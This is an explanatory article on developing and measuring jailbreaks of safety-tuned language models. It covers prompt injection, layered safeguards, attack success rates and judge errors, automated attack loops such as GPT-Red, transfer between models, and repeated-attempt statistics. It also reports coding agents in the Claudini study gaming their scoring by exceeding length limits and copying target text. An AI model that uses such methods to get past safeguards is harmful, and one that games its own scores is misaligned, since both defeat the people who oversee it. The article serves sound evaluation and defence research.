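# Developing and Testing Jailbreaks of Safety-Tuned Language Models

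## What a jailbreak is and what a test of one involves

A large language model is a program that answers or continues the text a user gives it. Companies that offer such models to the public train them further, a step called safety tuning, so that they decline certain requests, such as for help with a weapon or with breaking into a computer network. The companies usually add other safeguards too. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a safety-tuned model that gets past the safeguards and produces behaviour they are meant to prevent.

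Developers, academic researchers and hobbyists all look for jailbreaks. Organised efforts to find them are called red teaming. People used to do this mainly to learn what kinds of weakness a model had, but *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) observes that they increasingly do it to calculate an attack success rate (ASR) and rank models or attack methods by it. The ASR depends on several choices that readers cannot see from the figure alone.

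The word "jailbreak" has a looser and a stricter sense. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses the looser one, describing jailbreaks as unusual ways of prompting a model to bypass its safeguards and unblock behaviours the company wants to prevent. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, has a stricter definition, which requires a harmful request that the model would normally refuse. The attacker turns this request into a different prompt, and the jailbreak succeeds if the answer fulfils the intent of the original request. Under both definitions, what counts as a jailbreak depends on the safeguards. For instance, Anthropic does not try to stop people from making Claude reveal its system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, because it publishes those instructions. The same disclosure could be a failure for a company that keeps its instructions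 secret.

In a hypothetical case, a bakery chain has trained a model on its kitchen manuals so that staff can ask it how to make things. Customers use the same model on the chain's website, so the chain has also trained it to refuse requests for its ginger cake recipe. A customer asks for the recipe, and the model refuses. The customer then jailbreaks the model by asking for a children's story about a baker who makes the cake, and the model writes one that contains the real quantities.

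### Plain failures, errors and prompt injection

Suppose instead that a customer asks how hot the oven should be, and the assistant gives the temperature from the secret recipe. The safeguard has failed, but nobody has bypassed it. Published tests have not always separated such failures from jailbreaks. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a study by Chu and colleagues, who had tested 17 jailbreak methods on 160 supposedly harmful requests. With no jailbreak applied, between 31% and 52% of the requests already counted as successes, depending on the model, and in some categories the share reached 94%. Many of the requests were not harmful, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten in the political category, Chouldechova and colleagues found one whose answer would clearly break OpenAI's policy, seven that were borderline and two that were plainly acceptable. A high score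 on such a set is little evidence about safeguards, because there was often nothing for them to stop.

Ordinary errors also differ from jailbreaks. An assistant that gives the wrong closing time has made a mistake without being attacked, and safeguards make mistakes too. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) distinguishes an automated filter failing to notice dangerous content from a user tricking the filter with an unusual prompt, and only the trick is a jailbreak. The two can be hard to tell apart, since a parent who innocently asks for a bedtime story about ginger cake, and gets the quantities, has typed much the same words as the attacker. Testers can largely avoid the question of intent by looking for a technique, meaning a way of rewording or framing requests that somebody can write down and reuse.

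Prompt injection is the term people most often confuse with jailbreaking. It exploits the fact that a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel, so a sentence on a web page can work as a command. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, compares this to the old flaw that lets attackers slip commands into databases. In NIST's scheme, a jailbreak comes from the system's primary user. Indirect prompt injection comes from a third party who controls a document, web page or other input the model will take in, and the user is often the victim. For example, a flour supplier could hide a line on its price page telling AI systems to order fifty sacks, and the bakery's assistant could read it while looking up prices for an innocent user.

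An injection can also succeed without involving any forbidden subject. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that the company used against an AI-run vending machine in its office. The attacker got the machine's agent to cut an expensive item's price to $0.50 and to cancel another customer's order. Changing prices is a normal part of running a vending machine, and the problem was that an attacker had requested the change.

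Prompt injection and jailbreaking can occur together. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) treats them as successive steps of one attack. Injection gets the attacker's instructions into the model's context, and jailbreaking then gets the model to do what its training or standing instructions forbid. If the supplier's hidden line used the story trick to extract the recipe, it would be both. The terms have been used inconsistently for years. Willison (2024), a software developer who writes about language models, complained that people wrote "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking, and Willison, in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, objected that an earlier NIST report had treated one as a subset of the other. NIST's 2025 edition classes a jailbreak as a "direct prompting attack", a category that also includes direct prompt injection.

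The distinction between jailbreaks and indirect injection determines the tester's role. In a jailbreak test, the tester acts as the user and can type anything, whereas in an indirect injection test, the tester may control only one paragraph of one email. For every GPT‑Red scenario, OpenAI states what the attacker controls and what counts as success, which would be good practice for jailbreak tests too.

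### The layers a test may meet

Claude Fable 5, a model Anthropic released in June 2026, has four kinds of safeguards: safety training, classifiers, access controls and offline monitoring. Other developers combine similar safeguards.

Safety training makes the model itself more likely to refuse dangerous requests. A safety classifier is a separate, usually smaller AI system that checks requests or answers during the conversation and blocks those it scores as dangerous. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the user gets a notice and a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, handles the request instead.

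Access controls limit who can use a model and how. Anthropic lets some users work with models whose output its classifiers do not restrict, and NIST mentions limits on the number of queries and on the settings a user may change. Monitoring takes place after the model has answered. Anthropic runs more powerful classifiers offline to find jailbreaks and attempted jailbreaks in past conversations. A provider that finds one can ban the account or fix the weakness. This can shorten the time a technique remains useful, but it cannot take back an answer the attacker already has.

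The bakery can have all four. Besides the trained refusals, a filter compares each outgoing answer with the recipe card and blocks any that contains a true quantity. The filter does not apply to staff who log in. A manager reviews the day's conversations every evening. The children's story gets past the trained refusals because it no longer looks like a request for a recipe, but the filter still blocks the answer if it contains a true quantity. A customer would need a second trick to get past the filter, and the manager could still find the conversation that evening.

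A dispute in June 2026 concerned this point. Shortly after the release of Fable 5, a well-known jailbreaker who goes by Pliny the Liberator posted screenshots and announced a successful jailbreak. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that coaxing a model past its conversational refusals is a familiar weakness of nearly all language models and leaves the separate classifiers in force. That is right about how such systems work, but the public had mainly Anthropic's own review as evidence of whether the classifiers held in this case.

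Still, several layers protect better than one only if they fail on different prompts. If one attack in ten gets past the trained refusals, one in ten gets past the classifier, and the two failures are independent, one attack in a hundred gets past both. If the same attacks beat both layers, the figure stays at one in ten. NIST warns that detection systems built on language models may have "correlated failures" with the models they monitor. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* provides some evidence that layers can fail differently. In its tests, probes (low-compute measurements of the model's internal activity) and an external classifier each caught things the other missed. So a tester who has beaten one layer has to test the others, and preferably the whole system at once.

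### Taking a test apart

Chouldechova and colleagues set out a notation for jailbreak tests that, slightly simplified, covers nearly everything that follows.

The base request, *P*, is a harmful request stated plainly. A technique, *t*, turns *P* into a new prompt, *t*(*P*). A tester can also send *P* unchanged to get the baseline that any technique has to beat.

*L* is the target model together with its settings: the system prompt, the limit on answer length, the temperature (how random the choice of words is) and, where the test includes them, the safeguards. Some attacks change these settings instead of the wording. The resulting answer is *R* = *L*(*t*(*P*)).

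A test result applies only to the *L* that was tested, meaning one model with one set of safeguards. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions and estimated what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably. The estimates differed more than a hundredfold. It is also easy to misidentify the model being tested. In the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic said that some of the outputs presented had not come from Fable 5. SecurityWeek gives no cause for this, but where a blocked request passes to another model, a careless tester could credit the answer to the wrong one.

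The judge, *J*, takes the answer and the base request, *P*, and returns 1 for a success or 0 for a failure. It may be a person, a second language model, or a crude rule that searches the answer for certain phrases. *SoK* explains that *J* receives *P* rather than the reworded prompt because the technique may have changed the wording so much that nobody could match the answer to the attacker's intent. In the bakery example, a judge who saw only the request for a story would have to count any decent story about a baker as a success.

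With *n* base requests and one attempt at each, the attack success rate is the average of the judge's verdicts:

ASR = [*J*(*R*₁; *P*₁) + … + *J*(*R*ₙ; *P*ₙ)] / *n*

The attack success rate (ASR) is usually the share of base requests for which an attack succeeds, not the share of attacks that succeed. Some studies define it differently, and studies also vary in how they count repeated attempts. Two ASRs can be validly compared only under conditions that many published comparisons do not meet.

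The true standard, *s*, also returns 1 or 0, and it returns 1 exactly when the answer is the behaviour the safeguards exist to prevent. If there is a written policy, one can think of *s* as the verdict of an expert who knows the policy and has time to apply it. Testers want to know *s*, but they rarely have it for thousands of answers, so they use *J*, which can differ greatly from *s*.

### The bakery's test

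The bakery owner writes ten base requests. Eight ask for the quantity of an ingredient, one asks for the oven temperature, and one asks whether the cake contains nuts. The judge is a rule that returns 0 if the answer contains an apology or a phrase like "can't share", and 1 otherwise.

First the owner sends the ten requests unchanged to a copy of the model with no filter. The assistant refuses the eight questions about quantities and answers the other two, which gives a baseline of 0.2. Then the owner applies the technique by wrapping each request in a children's story, and sends all ten again. Finally the owner repeats this second run through the live website, where the filter is on. When the filter blocks an answer, the customer sees "Please ask at the counter." The table gives the verdicts for the two runs with stories.

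| Answer before any filtering | Requests | *J*, no filter | *s*, no filter | *J*, filter on | *s*, filter on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says whether the cake has nuts | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Gives the true oven temperature | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gives an invented quantity | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Gives a true quantity | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Apologises, then gives a true quantity | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
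| Refuses | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average over ten requests** | | **0.6** | **0.4** | **0.7** | **0.1** |

Without the filter, the owner would report an ASR of 0.6, while the true figure is 0.4. The nut question should not have been in the set, because the bakery prints that information on the label, and two of the stories contain quantities that the model made up. The judge also undercounted, missing a real leak because it came after an apology. Even 0.4 overstates the technique's effect, because the oven temperature leaks without any story. Under *SoK*'s stricter definition, only the eight requests that the assistant had refused can be jailbroken, and the story elicited a true quantity for three of them.

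The test is most misleading on the live website. The filter stops every true quantity and lets through only the oven temperature, which is not a quantity of anything. Real leaks fall from four to one, but the ASR rises from 0.6 to 0.7 because the judge counts "Please ask at the counter" as a success, since it contains no apology. An owner who looked only at the two rates would conclude that the filter had made things worse.

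Chouldechova and colleagues give the general relation. Let α be the true success rate, the one that *s* would yield. TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of real successes that the judge marks 1, and FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of failures that it also marks 1. Then on average

ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

In the run without the filter, the judge caught three of the four real leaks and wrongly counted three of the six other answers as leaks, for a measured leak rate of 0.75 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6. With the filter on, it caught the one remaining leak but wrongly counted six of the nine other answers as leaks. The judge used the same rule in both runs, but its error rates changed because the answers changed, so a judge checked against one target may be inaccurate on another.

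A better judge would fix most of this, but someone must still define *s*. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a tester who defines undesirable behaviour as any answer containing the word "hibiscus". A judge could apply this definition without error, but the resulting rate would have nothing to do with safety. The bakery owner faces a milder version of this problem. If the owner only wants to protect the recipe, an invented quantity is harmless. If the owner also objects to the assistant going along with such requests, the two invented quantities count as failures of the safeguards, and the true rate without the filter rises from 0.4 to 0.6 even though the answers are the same.

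The owner may not need a rate. Chouldechova and colleagues largely exempt red teaming that serves as an existence proof, which aims to find out whether something can happen. For that purpose, one correct quantity obtained through the live website and checked against the recipe card would be more useful than the 0.7.

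## How a jailbreak technique is developed and revised

Unlike the bakery owner, who wrote one story and used it once, a tester who is developing a technique expects the first version to fail and spends most of the time deciding what to change. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes this work as a loop of four steps. The attacker proposes variants and sends them to the target model, scores the answers, selects the most promising variants, and uses them to update how new ones are proposed. The steps are the same whether a person works by hand or a program sends thousands of queries.

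Progress depends on how much the attacker can learn from a failure. Suppose the bakery's model had written the children's story but left out the quantities. The owner would know that the story had got past the refusal, and would keep the setting and change only the part about amounts. A flat refusal would have been much less useful. Automated attacks have the same difficulty. *Red-TTT* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses an attacking model that retrains itself while it works on each base request. On hard requests nearly every attempt fails, so a score of 0 or 1 gives the model little to learn from. *Red-TTT* therefore gives partial credit for answers that partly fulfil the request, and reduces the credit when a prompt drifts from the base request.

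What the attacker can observe also matters. In what Nasr and colleagues call the white-box setting, the attacker has the whole model and can calculate how a small change to the prompt would alter the output. With less access, the attacker sees only the probabilities the model gives to possible next words, or, with less still, only the finished text, which is all that most users of a commercial chatbot see. Even a little more information than that can help a great deal. When Nasr and colleagues attacked four detectors of malicious prompts, their program also received each detector's confidence score, which showed how close a failed attempt had come. It succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of the detectors and 71% against the fourth. Against a defence against prompt injection, the success rate rose from 76% to 95% once the attacker knew how the defence worked.

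### From role play to automated search

The loop predates public interest in jailbreaks. *Active Attacks* (2025) traces it to safety researchers who, around 2020, had people break a model, repaired it, and had people break it again. In 2022 Perez and colleagues automated the attacks, using one language model to write them and a classifier to score the answers. The prompts that became famous in early 2023 were still written by hand, and many of them asked the model to play a character. Researchers then wrote programs that altered these prompts or searched for new ones.

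Chu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreakRadar*, sorted 17 methods into six families by where the prompt comes from, and tested them on nine models. Chouldechova and colleagues later found that many of the study's 160 requests were harmless. The table gives the range of average success rates within each family, first on the models alone and then with eight extra defences running together.

| Family | Where the prompt comes from | Models alone | With eight defences |
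|---|---|---|---|
| Human-based | Users wrote it and shared it online | 43–62% | 0% |
| Obfuscation-based | The tester encodes, translates or rewords the request | 16–63% | 2–36% |
| Heuristic-based | A program varies existing jailbreaks and keeps the best | 58–87% | 0% |
| Feedback-based | A program revises the prompt using scores or gradients | 45–65% | 2–19% |
| Fine-tuning-based | A model trained for the purpose writes it | 34–56% | 0–4% |
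| Generation-parameter-based | The request stays plain and the tester changes the model's settings | 68% | not tested |

Several of these methods did worse than plain requests, which succeeded 42% of the time. Some models could not answer the encoded requests because they could not decode them. Others apparently detected the attack. The best-known role-play prompt in the study succeeded on 99% of requests to GPT-3.5 but on none to Llama 3. When Chu and colleagues sent the same requests without a jailbreak, Llama 3 answered 39% of them.

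The averages also hide how much the techniques raised the success rate for requests the models usually refused. For illegal activities, the rate was 3% with plain requests and 42% with jailbreaks.

The methods rank differently in the last column. The most successful method's rate fell from 87% to zero, and nearly every other method that started from a known jailbreak also fell to zero, because their prompts resembled one another and a detector could learn the pattern. Methods that wrote more natural and varied prompts still worked some of the time. A developer who optimises only for success against a model without a filter may therefore produce a jailbreak that an inexpensive filter stops.

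In 2026 researchers began to automate the design of the search itself. In *Claudini*, AI coding agents received 33 published attack methods with their results, wrote new search programs, ran them, read the scores and tried again. The agents mostly recombined existing ideas and adjusted settings, but this was enough to beat every method they had been given. They did much worse when they started with only one method, even though they could search the internet.

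### Who runs the loop

An individual tester usually sees only text, and the main resource they use is time. Testers have not always needed technical training. The top performer on Gray Swan's original contest platform was a lawyer from Melbourne, according to Kahn (2026) in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*. People are also good at noticing why an attempt failed. On a selected set of attacks against defended systems, Nasr and colleagues found that human contestants broke every case, while their automated search broke 69%. But the human result combines the attempts of more than 500 participants, and a case counted as broken if any of them succeeded.

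Contests with cash prizes attract this kind of effort on a large scale. Gray Swan, a security company in Pittsburgh, runs a platform called Arena where people compete to make AI models break their rules. Gray Swan (2024) counted 631 participants in its first competition, who made 100,000 attempts on 25 models and submitted 10,000 of them as jailbreaks. The prizes totaled $40,000, or 40 cents in prize money per attempt. Gray Swan's chief executive told Kahn that open models from Chinese laboratories were often jailbroken within minutes, while models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours but were usually jailbroken within about a day.

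The Arena relaunched in October 2026 with a $300,000 contest in indirect prompt injection, sponsored by Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. Contestants now attack agents that browse and use tools, which takes more technical skill than tricking a chatbot, and Kahn reports that fewer people are able and willing to do it. Models on the public platform have guardrails. Gray Swan also runs private contests for laboratories, where vetted contestants who sign confidentiality agreements sometimes attack models without guardrails. Results from one kind of contest may not apply to the other.

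Contests are best at showing that a weakness exists. In an earlier contest on prompt injection, which Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) analysed, 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models. Every model failed at least once, according to Gray Swan's *Latest News*. But the contestants chose which models to attack, so the number of successes against a model partly reflects how many people thought it worth attacking.

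Academic search programs more often run on open models, which researchers can inspect and query on their own hardware. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study of automated judging, left out commercial models partly because sending them harmful requests for judging often got accounts suspended. Methods vary widely in how many queries and how much time they need. GCG, a white-box method from 2023 that adds a string of apparently meaningless text to a request, sends 512 queries at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in all, to refine one short string. Chu and colleagues took about 36 hours on average to run GCG on their 160 requests, but under six to run GPTFuzz, which alters existing prompts and succeeded almost as often. They warn that such timings are rough because many methods depend on outside services.

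A laboratory can train the attacker and the target together, which no outsider can do. OpenAI did this with GPT‑Red, which it described in July 2026 and aimed mainly at prompt injection. GPT‑Red trained against a group of defending models, earning rewards for causing valid failures while the defenders earned rewards for resisting and still completing their tasks. As the defenders improved, old attacks stopped working and GPT‑Red had to find new ones. OpenAI said this took computing power on the scale of some of its largest post-training runs. An early version found a new class of attack that imitates the model's own reasoning. The success rate of these attacks reached at least 95% on GPT‑5.1 but was below 10% on GPT‑5.6 Sol, after OpenAI had used the automated attackers in training.

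OpenAI also tested GPT‑Red on a copy of the contest that Dziemian and colleagues had studied, using scenarios that were not in its training. GPT‑Red found a successful attack on GPT‑5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. This looks like the opposite of what Nasr and colleagues had found the year before, but the two comparisons used different attackers and targets, and OpenAI did not state in its announcement how many attempts each side was allowed. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that a specially trained attacker can now outdo contestants at prompt injection. The result is weaker evidence about jailbreaks, where the attacker writes directly to the model and the forbidden subject is usually explicit.

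A persistent weakness of automated attackers, noted in OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI*, is that they tend either to repeat known strategies or to produce new ones that do not work. Rewarding only success encourages repetition, because a small change to an attack that works is the proposal most likely to succeed. One remedy is to use opponents that improve, as GPT‑Red does. *Active Attacks* similarly retrains the target after each round to resist what the attacker has just found. *AutoRISE* (2026), in which a coding agent edits the attack program, instead includes diversity and novelty in the score.

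### Developing on the target or on a substitute

A tester can develop a technique directly on the target model, or develop it on another model and then try it on the target. Direct development gives accurate feedback but leaves a record of failed attempts with the company that runs the model. Work on a substitute stays private, and if the substitute is an open model, the tester has white-box access. However, the technique may exploit something peculiar to the substitute and so fail on the target.

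Chu and colleagues tested how well jailbreak prompts transfer between models by producing them on Vicuna, an open model, and sending them unchanged to eight other models. Across nine methods, the transferred prompts succeeded 44% of the time on average, compared with 40% for plain requests. PAIR, in which a language model rewrites the prompt after each failure, averaged 63% when run directly on each of the eight models. Its transferred prompts succeeded 40% of the time, no better than plain requests, and GCG's transferred prompts did worse than plain requests.

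LAA, the method that transferred best, dropped from 85% to 63%, an average that includes 99% on GPT‑3.5 and 21% on Llama 2. Chu and colleagues think LAA did well because it starts from a template that suits many models. They also think transfer tends to depend more on a prompt's meaning than on its exact characters. Zou reports in *Current State of AI Agent Security* that 15% to 50% of attacks on AI agents in Gray Swan's Arena contests also worked on other models.

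An attack method can transfer to a new model even if the prompts it produces do not. The *Claudini* agents developed a search program on three small open models by trying to make them output random strings of text. The same program then succeeded on all 50 test instructions against a much larger model that Meta had hardened against prompt injection, while the best older method succeeded on 82% after tuning. The program still needed white-box access to the larger model to write each attack. This is good evidence that the agents had found a better way of searching, but it does not show that prompts prepared on a small model would work on a closed one.

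A jailbreak can be developed on a close copy of the target before it is used on the real system. GPT‑Red developed its attack on the vending machine in OpenAI's office using a simulation that closely matched the real system and let it see which tools the agent used. The attack then achieved all three of its goals on the live machine.

### How the loop misleads its author

Keeping the variant with the highest score is the point of the loop, and also the reason that the winning score is usually too high. Suppose a tester writes fifty variants, and each has a true success rate of 20%. The tester tries each one on 20 requests. A typical variant succeeds on four, but chance moves some above that and others below. The probability that a given variant succeeds on eight or more is about 3%, and the probability that at least one of the fifty does so is

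1 − (1 − 0.032)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.80

The best variant will typically show about 40%, and the average winning score, over many repetitions of the whole exercise, is about 42%. The tester has done nothing dishonest and has recorded every answer correctly. Yet the technique that seems to have doubled the success rate is exactly as good as the other 49. (The calculation treats all the attempts as independent. If a few easy requests succeed with every variant, the scores lie closer together and the winner's advantage shrinks.)

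Real variants differ in their true success rates, so the highest-scoring one is usually better than average, though by less than it appears. If the true rates varied around 20% with a standard deviation of five percentage points, the highest-scoring variant would score roughly 43% but have a true rate of about 25%.

The remedy is to stop changing the winning variant and test it on held-out requests, which played no part in choosing it. In the original example, it would then succeed on about four requests in 20. On 100 held-out requests, the result would nearly always fall between 12% and 28%, which clearly rules out 40%. Repeating the test on the original 20 requests can expose luck that came from randomness in the model's answers, but it can't show whether the tester may also have chosen a variant that happens to suit those requests.

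Held-out requests remain useful only while nobody uses them to make choices. If the tester tries five equally good finalists on the same 100 requests and reports the best score, the expected score is again too high, at about 25%. A tester who revises the technique after a disappointing result and tests it again on the same set has made that set part of development.

*Claudini* shows that an attack's development score can be a very poor guide to its success on other requests. In one experiment, the researchers tuned attacks on a single harmful request and tested them on 40 others. During development they measured progress by the loss, which falls as the model comes closer to giving the desired output. One older method reached a loss of 0.01 but succeeded on only 30% of the other requests, while the agents' best method succeeded on 80% despite a much higher loss of 0.13. Late in one run, an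 agent ran out of real improvements and began to exploit the scoring, partly by exceeding the permitted length and searching for lucky random starting points. Its development score improved dramatically, but its results on the held-out requests did not.

Held-out tests can miss a shortcut that works on every test item. Another agent in the same study copied the text it was supposed to elicit into its own starting prompt. This gave it the best score of any agent on new random strings too, because the trick worked on all of them. The weakness appeared only when the researchers tried the method on a different task and model, where it did worse than the tuned older methods. To support a claim that a technique is general, a developer also has to test it on held-out models and kinds of request.

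Defenders can make the corresponding mistake by repairing a model against a fixed collection of attacks and then testing it on similar ones. Nasr and colleagues re-examined the defence that Meta's hardened model uses. The defence's developers had reported a 2% success rate for a standard set of attacks, but a search adapted to the defence reached 96%. OpenAI reports that only about one in 2,000 of GPT‑Red's direct injections still works on GPT‑5.6 Sol. For the same reason, this is strong evidence that the model resists GPT‑Red but weaker evidence that it resists other attackers, even though the test used held-out scenarios.

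Testing on new requests also doesn't correct for a faulty judge, which will make the same kinds of mistake on them. A technique can raise its score by eliciting more harmful answers, or by eliciting harmless answers that the judge mistakes for harmful ones. Suppose 10% of answers are real successes, and the judge counts 90% of these and 5% of the failures as successes. The measured success rate is then 13.5%. If a new variant makes the failures look more convincing, so that the judge counts 40% of them as successes, the measured rate rises to 45% with no additional real successes, and the loop will keep the variant.

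*A Coin Flip for Safety* found signs that attacks can score well because of an automated judge's mistakes. It had people label answers that the judge had counted as harmful. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate but the lowest after correction for the judge's false alarms. Best-of-N makes many slightly altered attempts and counts a success if the judge accepts any answer, so it accumulates false alarms even though it isn't designed to exploit them. Other attacks use the judge's score directly to guide the search. In the attacks tracked step by step, people did not find the answers consistently more harmful as the search went on.

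Comparisons can also be unfair when the same judge guides an attack and scores it. Chu and colleagues noticed that some developers used their own judge to determine when an attack had succeeded and could stop, then used it again to compare their method with rivals that had never been adjusted to it. Hu and colleagues controlled for the number of attempts by giving their retrained attacker and an otherwise identical frozen one 120 each. Retraining raised the average success rate from 55.9% to 72.4%. But it rewarded high confidence scores from a classifier that also helped decide what counted as a success, so some of the gain may reflect a better fit to the classifier rather than better attacks. Telling the two apart would require a judge that played no part in the training. Nasr and colleagues checked their attacks by hand.

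## How the number of attempts changes the result

The same prompt can give different results each time it is sent. It may fail on the first try and work on the fifth, or work one day and fail the next. Two testers can therefore report very different success rates for the same technique and model if one sends each prompt once and the other keeps trying until something works.

### Why a prompt can work once and then fail

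A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. The first few tokens matter a lot in a jailbreak test, because an answer that opens with an apology usually goes on to refuse. Suppose the bakery's model starts its answer to the story prompt with "Sorry" 80% of the time and "Once" 20% of the time, and that first word determines whether it refuses or gives the recipe. If the owner sends the same prompt five times, the model should give the recipe about once.

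The temperature setting changes these odds. The software raises each probability to the power 1/*T*, where *T* is the temperature, and rescales the results so they add up to one. At *T* = 1 the probabilities don't change. At *T* = 0.5 the software squares them, which gives 0.64 and 0.04, and the chance of a story falls to 0.04/0.68, or about 6%. At *T* = 0 it always picks the most likely token, so the prompt never works. But if "Once" had started at 60%, the prompt would work every time at *T* = 0.

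Lowering a target model's temperature can help or hurt an attack. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) found that success rates varied by up to 18 percentage points between temperatures of 0 and 1, and that different attacks did best at different temperatures.

Even a temperature of 0 does not guarantee identical answers from a commercial service. The Qualcomm researchers sent 20 harmless prompts ten times each to two Claude models at that setting. Haiku 4.5's answers matched exactly 98.5% of the time, but Sonnet 4.6's matched only 58.5% of the time. One known cause is rounding. Processors can add long lists of numbers in a different order depending on what else they are handling, which can slightly change the rounded result and switch the choice between two almost equally likely tokens. However, an exact-match test counts even trivial differences in wording, and the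 experiment does not show how often a refusal would turn into compliance.

A provider may also update a model, its standing instructions or a classifier without changing the service's name. Repeating a test ten times in one afternoon will not reveal this, because all ten attempts run on the same version. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used dated versions of OpenAI's models to avoid the problem. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, it used whatever version the service supplied at the time, so a later tester may not be able to repeat those runs on the same version.

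### One success or success every time

Let *p* be the probability that a single attempt succeeds, and suppose that *p* stays the same and that the attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, so *k* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The chance of at least one success is what remains:

P(at least one success in *k* attempts) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If *p* is 2%, a single attempt will probably fail, but the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 86.7%. Promptfoo's *Why Attack Success Rate (ASR) Isn't Comparable Across Jailbreak Papers* describes an attack that works on 1% of attempts but reaches a reported rate of 98%, only because the tester makes 392 attempts at each request and counts the request as a success if any of them works.

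The chance that every attempt succeeds comes from multiplying *p* by itself:

P(success in all *k* attempts) = *p*ᵏ

At *p* = 2%, a prompt has a 1 in 2,500 chance of working twice in a row. Even a prompt that works 90% of the time, which most people would call reliable, has only a 35% chance of working ten times in a row.

The first formula suits an attacker who needs one answer and can recognise it. A rival baker who wants the ginger cake recipe can keep asking, bake a small cake from each answer and stop when one tastes right. Somebody who asks for a computer exploit can likewise run each answer to see whether it works. The second formula suits an attacker who sells a prompt to strangers, or who builds it into software that acts on the answers before anybody reads them. Many attackers fall in between. They may need help with dozens of different requests for a long project, and they will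 care most about the share that a prompt gets the model to answer on the first or second try.

Both formulas ignore the consequences of failed attempts. He and colleagues point out that commercial providers limit how fast a customer may send requests, and that repeated harmful requests can lead to warnings or a suspended account. Suppose each failed attempt carries a 10% chance that the provider closes the account. An attacker with *p* = 2% who keeps trying until an attempt succeeds or the account is closed will succeed with probability 0.02/(0.02 + 0.98 × 0.1), or about 17%. That is far below 86.7%, though an attacker who can easily open new accounts will recover much of the difference.

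The attempts may not be independent either. At a temperature near 0, resending the same prompt adds very little to the chance of success. If the attacker learns from each failure, however, *p* rises over successive attempts.

### Two models with the same average

The formulas apply to one request at a time, but a test covers many requests, and some are much easier to jailbreak than others. For example, two models could each have an average success rate of 10% when a tester tries every request once. In the first model, every request has a 10% chance of success on each attempt. In the second, a tenth of the requests always succeed and the rest never do.

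With ten attempts at each request, the first model gives way at least once on 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, of the requests. The second stays at 10%, because more attempts do nothing for the requests that never succeed. If all ten attempts must succeed, the first model's rate drops to one in ten billion, while the second is still at 10%. The table adds a third, mixed model whose average is also 10%. Most of its requests hardly ever succeed, a few nearly always do, and others lie between. (Their probabilities follow a beta distribution with parameters 0.1 and 0.9.)

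| Share of requests with | Every request at 10% | Mixed | A tenth always, the rest never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on one attempt | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Success on both of two attempts | 1% | 5.5% | 10% |
| At least one success in 10 | 65% | 26% | 10% |
| At least one success in 100 | over 99.9% | 41% | 10% |
| Success on all of 10 | almost 0% | 1.3% | 10% |

For a given average success rate per attempt, repeated attempts help an attacker most when all requests are equally hard and not at all when each request either always or never succeeds. If a tester knows only that the average is 10%, the share of requests that succeed at least once in ten attempts could be anywhere from 10% to 65%. Trying each request a second time narrows this range considerably, because the share that succeeds both times is 1% if all requests are equally hard and 10% if each always or never succeeds.

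Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk*, use this idea to predict the success rate for a large number of attempts from a much smaller number. Their method, SABER, uses the smaller number to estimate how the success probabilities vary across requests, again with a beta distribution. For example, it can estimate the rate at 1,000 attempts from 100, and the researchers report that such predictions are accurate.

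The forecast is least reliable for requests that have not succeeded yet. A request with a 0.1% chance of success per attempt fails 100 times in a row about 90% of the time, so a small test usually can't distinguish it from one that can never succeed. But over 1,000 attempts, it has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The forecast for such requests therefore depends largely on the assumed shape of the distribution.

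### Requiring a jailbreak to succeed repeatedly

Most published success rates use the more generous rule, which counts an attack as successful if any attempt works. Monteuuis and colleagues asked how high the rates would be under the stricter rule. They complain that some prompts worked in only five of ten attempts on the model they were built for, even though the method used to create them had a published success rate of 80% on a stronger, better protected model.

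One study tested four attacks on five open models with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters. Two versions of Llama Guard, Meta's classifier, served as judges. The usual rule counts a jailbreak after one verdict of "harmful", but the study also applied a stricter rule that requires *k* such verdicts in a row. Raising *k* from one to ten lowered the success rate in all 11 combinations of attack, model and judge examined. The study's summary describes a drop of up to 30 percentage points, but the detailed results for this comparison show drops of 12 to 24. The rate for PAIR, which rewrites a prompt after each failure, fell from 96% to 80%.

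Most of the unreliability in these figures came from the judge rather than the jailbreaks. With the judge's temperature at 0, the success rate was the same for ten verdicts as for one, and the researchers conclude that the judge's randomness caused the whole decline. Under the ten-verdict rule, one attack's success rate was 86% at a judge temperature of 0 and 32% at a temperature of 1. The experiment is good evidence that one verdict from a randomly varying judge is not enough. It is much weaker evidence about whether a prompt that worked once will work again, because testing that would require new answers from the target and a judge that gives consistent verdicts.

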